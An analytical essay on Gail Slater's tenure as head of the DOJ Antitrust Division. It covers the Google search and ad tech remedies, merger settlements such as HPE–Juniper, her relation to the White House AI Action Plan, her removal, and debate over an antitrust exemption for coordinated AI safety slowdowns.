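The limits on AI products mostly concern deals with phone makers and browser companies. Google may not require a phone maker to install Gemini to get its app store, make payments for its search engine conditional on also taking Gemini, or forbid the phone maker to install a rival's assistant. These limits cover AI products that mainly answer questions on a wide range of subjects, so they do not apply to the AI features in Gmail or Google Photos. Deals that make Gemini the default must come up for renewal every year, which gives rivals "a chance to compete for key placements", according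 to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). But Google can still use its search profits to outbid them each time, which is why the government had wanted to end the payments for search altogether.

Mehta refused to ban the payments because a ban would hurt the companies that receive them, including small browser developers who depend on the money. He left Chrome with Google because courts order breakups only with great caution and the government had not shown that milder remedies would fail. He also reasoned that lawful conduct, above all the quality of Google's search engine, had helped preserve the monopoly, that Google's illegal contracts had not shut rivals out of Chrome, and that most Chrome users live abroad. He expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

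The judge rejected the demands about publishers and AI investments because neither had anything to do with what Google had done wrong. The publisher demand would have given writers and publishers some of the protection that Kanter had called for at Stanford. The Division therefore kept pursuing Kanter's concern in court during Slater's tenure, even though she did not mention it in her AI speeches.

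In July 2026 the government asked the federal appeals court in Washington to reverse the decision that let Google keep paying Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October Google asked the same court to throw out the monopoly finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Both sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

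Google and the Justice Department are fighting over how to carry out Judge Mehta's order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that Google told Mehta the government is demanding more than he intended. Slater had preferred lawsuits to regulation partly because she saw them as less intrusive, but this remedy requires a technical committee and a judge to supervise Google for six years.

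### The ad tech case

The second Google case concerns the software that places advertisements on websites. Publishers use Google's DFP to manage their ad space, and Google's AdX exchange auctions that space to advertisers. The Antitrust Division sued under Kanter in January 2023. In April 2025, a month after Slater took office, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized these markets and tied the two products together. According to the Department of Justice, she found that this had harmed publishers and ultimately "consumers of information on the open web", which was consistent with Slater's view of how monopolies affect news.

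Slater's Division asked Judge Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and DFP. She refused on September 2, 2026, more than six months after Slater left (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). She instead ordered Google to connect both products to competing systems and barred its tool for advertisers from favoring its own exchange. A monitor will oversee the order for six years, rather than the fifteen the government requested.

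Brinkema thought a breakup would be too complex and that behavioral remedies could achieve the same result. She also objected that the government had not lined up a buyer. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) points out another factor, which was that AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of advertising on the open web. The department had argued in another court that AI made strong remedies more urgent, but in this one the prospect of disruption by AI helped Google avoid a breakup. Although a judge has to consider where a market is going, AI could shrink web advertising without giving publishers any better choice of exchange, leaving them worse off and still dependent on Google.

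Barry Lynn, who had welcomed Slater's first speech, later said in an interview that Kanter's team might have won "quite different outcomes", because Trump's Justice Department was chaotic and less focused (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). This is hard to believe in the search case, because Kanter's team had proposed the sale of Chrome, and Mehta's main objections were about the law and what the 2023 trial had proved. Lynn's view is more plausible for ad tech, where the difficulty of separating the products mattered more. In the same interview, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton said that enforcers had not hired enough engineers to answer Google on that point. But he thought enforcers had long neglected remedies in this way, which would make it Kanter's problem as much as Slater's.

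The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a "significant victory" and said it was still considering its options. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* interpreted these as including an appeal against the court's refusal to order a breakup. Publishers suing Google in New York have urged the judge there not to postpone their trial because of Google's own appeal, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

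The Justice Department and the FTC have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. This is a serious setback for Slater's argument about innovation, because the best historical evidence for that argument came from the breakup of the Bell System.

### Merger policy and the missing new cases

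In 2023 the Justice Department and the FTC issued merger guidelines that relied heavily on Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s onward. Many business lawyers expected Trump's appointees to withdraw them. Omeed Assefi, who ran the Division before Slater arrived, told its staff to keep applying them, and she endorsed his decision. Andrew Ferguson did the same at the FTC. He argued that guidelines would become "largely worthless" if every new administration changed them, as Thomas Stratmann of the Mercatus Center recounted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tweaks Instead of Tearing Up Biden's Antitrust Policies* (2025). The guidelines' reliance on old precedents fit Slater's second principle well, since she treated such precedents as good law.

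The Division uses its merger guidelines to decide which mergers are harmful, but not whether to sue or settle. Kanter preferred suing to block harmful mergers, because he doubted that partial fixes worked. Slater told senators she would be a "proponent" of settlements, which she said could remove the harm from a deal "if done right". Her Division let UnitedHealth buy the home healthcare company Amedisys, and Constellation buy the power producer Calpine, after the companies agreed to conditions. It also settled its suit against Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper, though she reportedly opposed the settlement.

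Under Slater, the Division also settled some conduct cases, including one against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents. The government had accused RealPage of helping landlords across the country collude. The case applied a principle Kanter had stated at Stanford, that fixing prices with rivals is illegal "whether or not an algorithm assists that collusion". Several states kept suing RealPage despite the Division's settlement.

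After Slater's removal, the Washington Examiner cited unnamed sources who said the Division had not filed a single new civil monopolization case or merger challenge under her. Administration officials were criticizing her record at the time. The claim fits what is known of her major contested cases, since the suits against Google, Apple, Visa, the concert company Live Nation and Hewlett Packard Enterprise all began before March 2025. But the Division files a complaint with any merger settlement that needs a judge's approval, so the claim can be true only of mergers it set out to block.

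The lack of a new monopolization case is weak evidence of leniency, because such cases take years to prepare and Slater had eleven months. Kanter filed the ad tech case about fourteen months after he took office, and it grew out of an investigation that had started under Trump. The lack of a new suit to block a merger is stronger evidence, because companies want to close their deals within months and the Division has to decide before they do. In 2025 the Division carried out six significant merger investigations and the FTC carried out ten, according to figures from the law firm Dechert that the Examiner cited. The newspaper also reported that the Division had let at least 180 deals close before the usual waiting period ended. That figure is weaker evidence of leniency, since most mergers do not harm competition.

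### Commentators' verdicts

In the spring of 2025, when commentators could judge Slater only by her speeches and the cases she had inherited, most of them saw continuity. Steptoe cited her hostility to Big Tech, her reliance on precedent and her preference for enforcement over regulation, and named merger settlements as the main exception. Stratmann also expected continuity on Big Tech and the guidelines, but he expected narrower cases, based on proof of harm to consumers and not on market share alone. He thought Slater should have doubts about suits like the one against Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which turned out to be a poor prediction of her views.

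MacCarthy, a professor at Georgetown, also thought the new enforcers were continuing their predecessors' approach. Slater, the attorney general and her deputy had all linked the Google cases to free speech, so he suspected that the administration was continuing them partly to make platforms friendlier to conservatives. He added that this motive would not weaken the legal case against Google. That is true in court, but the motive could affect whether the government settles. If officials mainly want changes in how a company moderates speech, they may accept those changes in place of a remedy, even though the company can make them without giving up any market power.

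In 2026, the law firm Proskauer still described Slater's tenure as a continuation of aggressive enforcement, framed in conservative terms, and cited the litigation against Google. It wrongly dated both Google cases to the Biden administration. Kanter had inherited the search case from the first Trump administration, so the continuity was less simple than Proskauer's account suggests. Proskauer called the turn to settlements the clearest change but said it was unclear whether Slater or other officials had pushed for it. Her statement to senators suggests that she favored settlements in principle, though not necessarily every one the department made.

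Sandeep Vaheesan, who works with Lynn at the Open Markets Institute, was much harsher. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Enforcement to Survive Through States, Private Parties* (2026), he wrote that Slater had "at least rhetorically" continued the revival of antitrust under Biden but had few accomplishments. He cited the settlements with UnitedHealth, Constellation and RealPage, and the failure to stop the Juniper deal. These examples support his view of her record on mergers, but he did not discuss the Google cases, in which Slater's Division twice went to trial seeking breakups that Kanter's had proposed and failed to win them both times.

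## Agreement and conflict with the Trump administration's AI policy

At Fordham, Slater presented antitrust enforcement as part of the AI Action Plan, the strategy that the White House published on July 23, 2025. Most of her aims appear in the plan, but it does not mention antitrust, and its only instruction to a competition agency is to reconsider its own cases. Slater had less freedom to act than she implied in her speeches, though the disputes that ended her tenure were about mergers and settlements, not AI.

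### What Slater took from the AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Slater placed her work in the first, quoting its aim to "create the conditions where private-sector-led innovation can flourish" and arguing that competition is one of those conditions. The White House had a different condition in mind. In the plan's full text, listed in the AGORA policy database as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that sentence leads straight into a section on removing "red tape and onerous regulation".

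Slater and the White House agreed most closely on open-weight models. Both valued them because start-ups can build on them without depending on a closed model's vendor. The White House left each developer to choose between open and closed models, and did not adopt Slater's condition that no single vendor should control a truly open model.

The plan also has a proposal for computing power, which start-ups need even if their models are free. A start-up that wants a lot of it must often sign a long contract with one of the largest cloud providers, and many cannot afford to. The White House therefore wanted spot and forward markets for computing, like those for commodities, where a start-up might buy three months of capacity without committing to three years. But a cloud provider could refuse to sell in those markets to keep computing power from a competing developer, and the plan has no remedy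 for that. Under Slater's policy, the Division could act against such a refusal if it could prove that the refusal broke the law.

Slater quoted the plan's phrase "top-down ideological bias" but favored a different solution. The phrase comes from a recommendation that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them objective. Slater wanted instead to keep the market open to developers with different outlooks. These approaches could conflict, because if federal contracts are valuable enough, every developer may adjust its models to one official idea of objectivity, leaving users with less variety.

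Slater and the White House both distrusted regulation. The White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send federal AI money. Slater could support all of this, since she had launched a task force against anticompetitive rules four months earlier. But she also held that antitrust is law enforcement, not regulation, and the White House did not treat that distinction as a reason to leave enforcement alone.

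Slater found her clearest political support in a speech by Vice President Vance, her former boss. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he promised that American laws would keep Big Tech, Little Tech and all other developers "on a level playing field". Slater said that this is the purpose of antitrust laws. In the passage she quoted, though, Vance had just promised not to "snuff out" start-ups, so he may have been thinking more about avoiding new regulations than about bringing antitrust lawsuits.

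### The FTC clause and the Nvidia investigation

In its recommendations on red tape, the White House called for a review of all FTC investigations opened under President Biden to ensure that none advanced "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of all the FTC's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, with the aim of changing or ending any that did the same.

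The clause names the FTC, not the Antitrust Division. The plan's only tasks for the Justice Department concern deepfakes, or AI-generated fake evidence. As written, the plan therefore did not affect Slater's cases. Five of the notes to her Fordham speech cite the plan, but she did not mention this clause.

In ML Strategies' *Does Trump's AI Action Plan Handcuff the FTC and Antitrust Enforcement?*, lawyers at Mintz doubted that the plan would leave the Antitrust Division's enforcement unaffected. They asked how far the FTC and the Division would have to "stand down" so that the administration's vision for AI could succeed. They were doubtful because the White House seemed to have decided that its AI priorities should override much of the competition and consumer protection enforcement in the field, whichever agency brought the case. Officials outside the antitrust agencies had also recently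 overruled the enforcers in merger cases.

The clause calls for a review only of investigations that began under Biden, a limit those early warnings did not dwell on. The FTC's plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers became public on September 30, 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*), a day after technology executives signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. The administration was therefore willing to investigate AI companies, but this consumer protection matter is little evidence of its willingness to bring AI monopoly cases.

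ML Strategies proposed the Nvidia investigation as a better test of the Division's independence. In August 2025 the Division was investigating whether Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had improperly acquired or misused market power. The White House, meanwhile, was concerned with Nvidia's sales to China and with arrangements for sharing the revenue with the government. A share of those sales would give the government a financial reason not to weaken the company.

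The investigation apparently led to no lawsuit under Slater, who reportedly filed no new monopolization cases. The Division can close an investigation without announcing it, so the lack of a suit does not show whether officials dropped the matter, and it does not show that the White House interfered.

The administration also revoked Biden's executive order on competition in August 2025. According to Axios (2025), the order had said the answer to foreign monopolies "is not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". Slater defended the revocation, saying that America First Antitrust did not mean letting "regulators and bureaucrats" prescribe outcomes. But a month later at Georgetown, she rejected national champions, making the same argument as the revoked order.

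A White House official later took a more relaxed view of AI markets than Slater had. In March 2026, six weeks after she left, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, said that concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now". He pointed to at least five leading developers that kept overtaking one another and advised enforcers to be wary of intervening, as Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reported. This is good evidence of competition among model developers, but it doesn't address Slater's concern about inputs, because five developers can compete fiercely while all depending on the same chip supplier.

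### The HPE–Juniper settlement

Slater had little control over some of her own cases, including the merger of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Juniper Networks. Both firms sell wireless networks to large companies, universities and hospitals. The Justice Department ranked HPE second and Juniper third in the American market, behind Cisco. HPE announced in January 2024 that it would buy Juniper for $14 billion.

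The department sued to block HPE's $14 billion acquisition of Juniper Networks on January 30, 2025, ten days into Trump's second term. Slater therefore inherited the lawsuit from Trump's appointees, not from Kanter. CRN's *DOJ Sues To Block HPE's $14B Acquisition Of Juniper Networks* quoted Omeed Assefi, then the Division's acting head, as saying that the companies wanted to consolidate an already concentrated market. The government argued that the deal would reduce three major suppliers to two, which would together hold 70% of the market, according to Bloomberg's *US Sues to Stop HPE $14B Deal to Buy Juniper Networks* (2025).

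The case involved AI because of Mist, Juniper's AI software for managing networks. Mist monitors a wireless network and finds where performance falls below a set standard, such as where devices connect too slowly or lose their connection as people move around a building. Fortune (2025) reported that the complaint alleged HPE's executives had worried for years about the growth Mist brought to Juniper. On this account, HPE was buying a competitor whose AI product it had struggled to match.

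The companies replied that the market was already competitive and that the merger would increase competition. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (2025) also said the deal would strengthen national security and America's "core tech" sector. Slater rejected this kind of national-champion argument at Georgetown that September, but her department had already allowed the merger.

The parties filed a settlement on June 27, 2025, and the companies closed the deal on July 2. A judge still had to approve the terms, as TechTarget (2025) noted. They had two main parts:

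- HPE had to sell Instant On, one of its wireless networking businesses, within 180 days to a buyer the department approved. The sale included the intellectual property, research staff and customer relationships, according to Verdict.
- HPE had to hold an auction to license the source code of Juniper's AI software for Mist. Fierce Network's *DoJ, HPE reach compromise on the $14B Juniper deal* reported that up to two competitors could buy licenses, which were perpetual and non-exclusive.

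The license covered the right product, since Mist had allegedly made Juniper a threat to HPE. HPE's customers can choose another supplier, so the license should help a competitor more than Bell's free patents helped makers of telephone equipment. But the settlement did not restore a third supplier of Juniper's size, because the competitor would still need its own equipment, engineers and sales staff, and HPE kept the rest of Juniper and the right to continue using the software.

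Senior officials disagreed about the settlement. Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff, called it "another key legal victory" for the Division. But the department fired two of the Division's senior officials, who, according to Axios, had not approved of the settlement. Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi that the terms did not seem to address the harms the department had alleged.

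The letter's criticism was reasonable, but a settlement can be weak without being improper. The government might have lost at trial, and Slater herself thought settlements could be a good use of the Division's resources. The firings are more troubling evidence because they suggest that officials who objected to a deal risked their jobs.

### Live Nation and Slater's removal

By early 2026 the Division's main dispute with the department's leadership was over Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. The Division was suing it for monopolization while senior officials were discussing a settlement. The week before Slater left, Bondi also overruled her on a personnel decision. Vance stayed out of these conflicts, according to Semafor's *US government’s antitrust chief ousted* (2026).

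On February 11, an official in the deputy attorney general's office dismissed a question about Slater's possible departure as "fake news". Slater announced the next day that she was leaving. Her deputy had quit a few days earlier.

In *Warren Statement on Trump DOJ Ousting Top Antitrust Official* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had voted to confirm Slater, alleged corruption and accused lawyers and lobbyists close to Trump of trying to sell merger approvals to the highest bidder. She offered no evidence in the statement and asked Congress to investigate. Semafor's reporting supports part of her account. It found that well-connected consultants had gone over the Division's head to get settlements for their clients, and that this had contributed to the friction. Such access may be improper without being a crime. To show corruption in the legal sense, investigators would need evidence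 that someone gave an official something of value in return for a decision.

The administration offered other explanations, mostly anonymously. One source said that firing Slater would help with "affordability", and criticized her for a trip to Paris without mentioning that she went for a conference of the OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries. The affordability explanation is odd, since antitrust enforcement is supposed to lower prices. A simpler explanation is that Trump and the department's leaders wanted more deals and she was an obstacle. This is compatible with Warren's suspicions, because lobbyists who want settlements do best with officials who already prefer them.

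A Semafor columnist argued that Trump had cared about antitrust only as a way to stop platforms from removing conservative speech. In the columnist's account, the White House lost interest because Elon Musk had since bought Twitter, and Meta and YouTube had cut back on policing political posts. MacCarthy had suspected something similar a year earlier. The theory explains why Slater had little support outside the Google cases, but not why the department kept asking for stronger remedies against Google after the platforms had changed their policies.

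None of the reported disputes was about AI policy. The HPE case involved AI software, but the reported disagreement was over whether to settle and who should decide. The Live Nation case concerned concert ticketing. It would therefore be wrong to say that the administration removed Slater because her views conflicted with the AI Action Plan. The disputes still mattered for AI, because an enforcer whose superiors can settle her cases cannot promise start-ups that she will protect them from a well-connected competitor.

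Assefi returned as acting head, and the department settled with Live Nation. Several states continued the case, and in April 2026 a federal jury found that the company had violated antimonopoly law. Assefi called the verdict "a great and historic outcome" and said he was also very proud of the settlement, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The verdict shows that the government had given up a case it could have won, though the Google cases make clear that winning wouldn't have guaranteed better remedies.

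Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward then began overseeing the Division directly in late June 2026, without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. In September he said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leadership merely to defer to unelected officials, as Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* reported. Slater was herself a Senate-confirmed political appointee, so her dispute with Bondi was over how one appointee should use her authority over another. Woodward's argument is a fair answer to a different view, that career lawyers should have the last word.

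### The request for an antitrust exemption

Slater's suspicion of companies that ask for regulation persisted after she left the Justice Department. In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development, warning that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within six months. He also called for an antitrust exemption to let competitors coordinate the slowdown, because competitors who agree to delay their products risk violating the Sherman Act.

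Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded on September 15 at an event at Georgetown. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because they are asking for "barriers to entry" that would protect them from challengers. According to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He also said that Trump would set the government's AI policy.

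Two days later a senior American official was more cautious, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. By October the administration's position had hardened. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The administration called this "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors away from an established company.

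Ferguson's reasoning closely matches Slater's warnings about large companies that lobby for regulation. In a note to her Fordham speech, she quoted Vance's advice in Paris that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, officials should ask who would benefit. Some critics on the other side of politics agreed. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse, but also proposed a structure for safety talks.

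The request had some support in Congress. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. Congressional support matters because an agency's promise not to sue does not bind private plaintiffs. On September 21, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a private suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that may have harmed paying subscribers. However, an exemption may not be necessary for every kind of cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to contributors and offered, as one possible position, that existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored safety work.

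Slater and Ferguson both suspected the companies' motives, but that suspicion does not settle whether the danger is real. Two developers might each want to spend six more months testing a model but expect to lose customers if they wait alone. Both would then release early, although both would prefer to wait. Slater's claim that nothing advances AI faster than competition makes this problem more plausible. She treated faster progress as the goal, so her argument offers no way to weigh speed against safety.

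An enforcer could accept that the problem is real and still oppose an exemption, because companies allowed to agree on safety delays might also use the talks to keep out newcomers. The usual alternative is a public rule that makes every developer wait, but Slater and Ferguson distrusted such rules too. Without an exemption or a rule, each company would have to decide on its own how much business to give up for caution.
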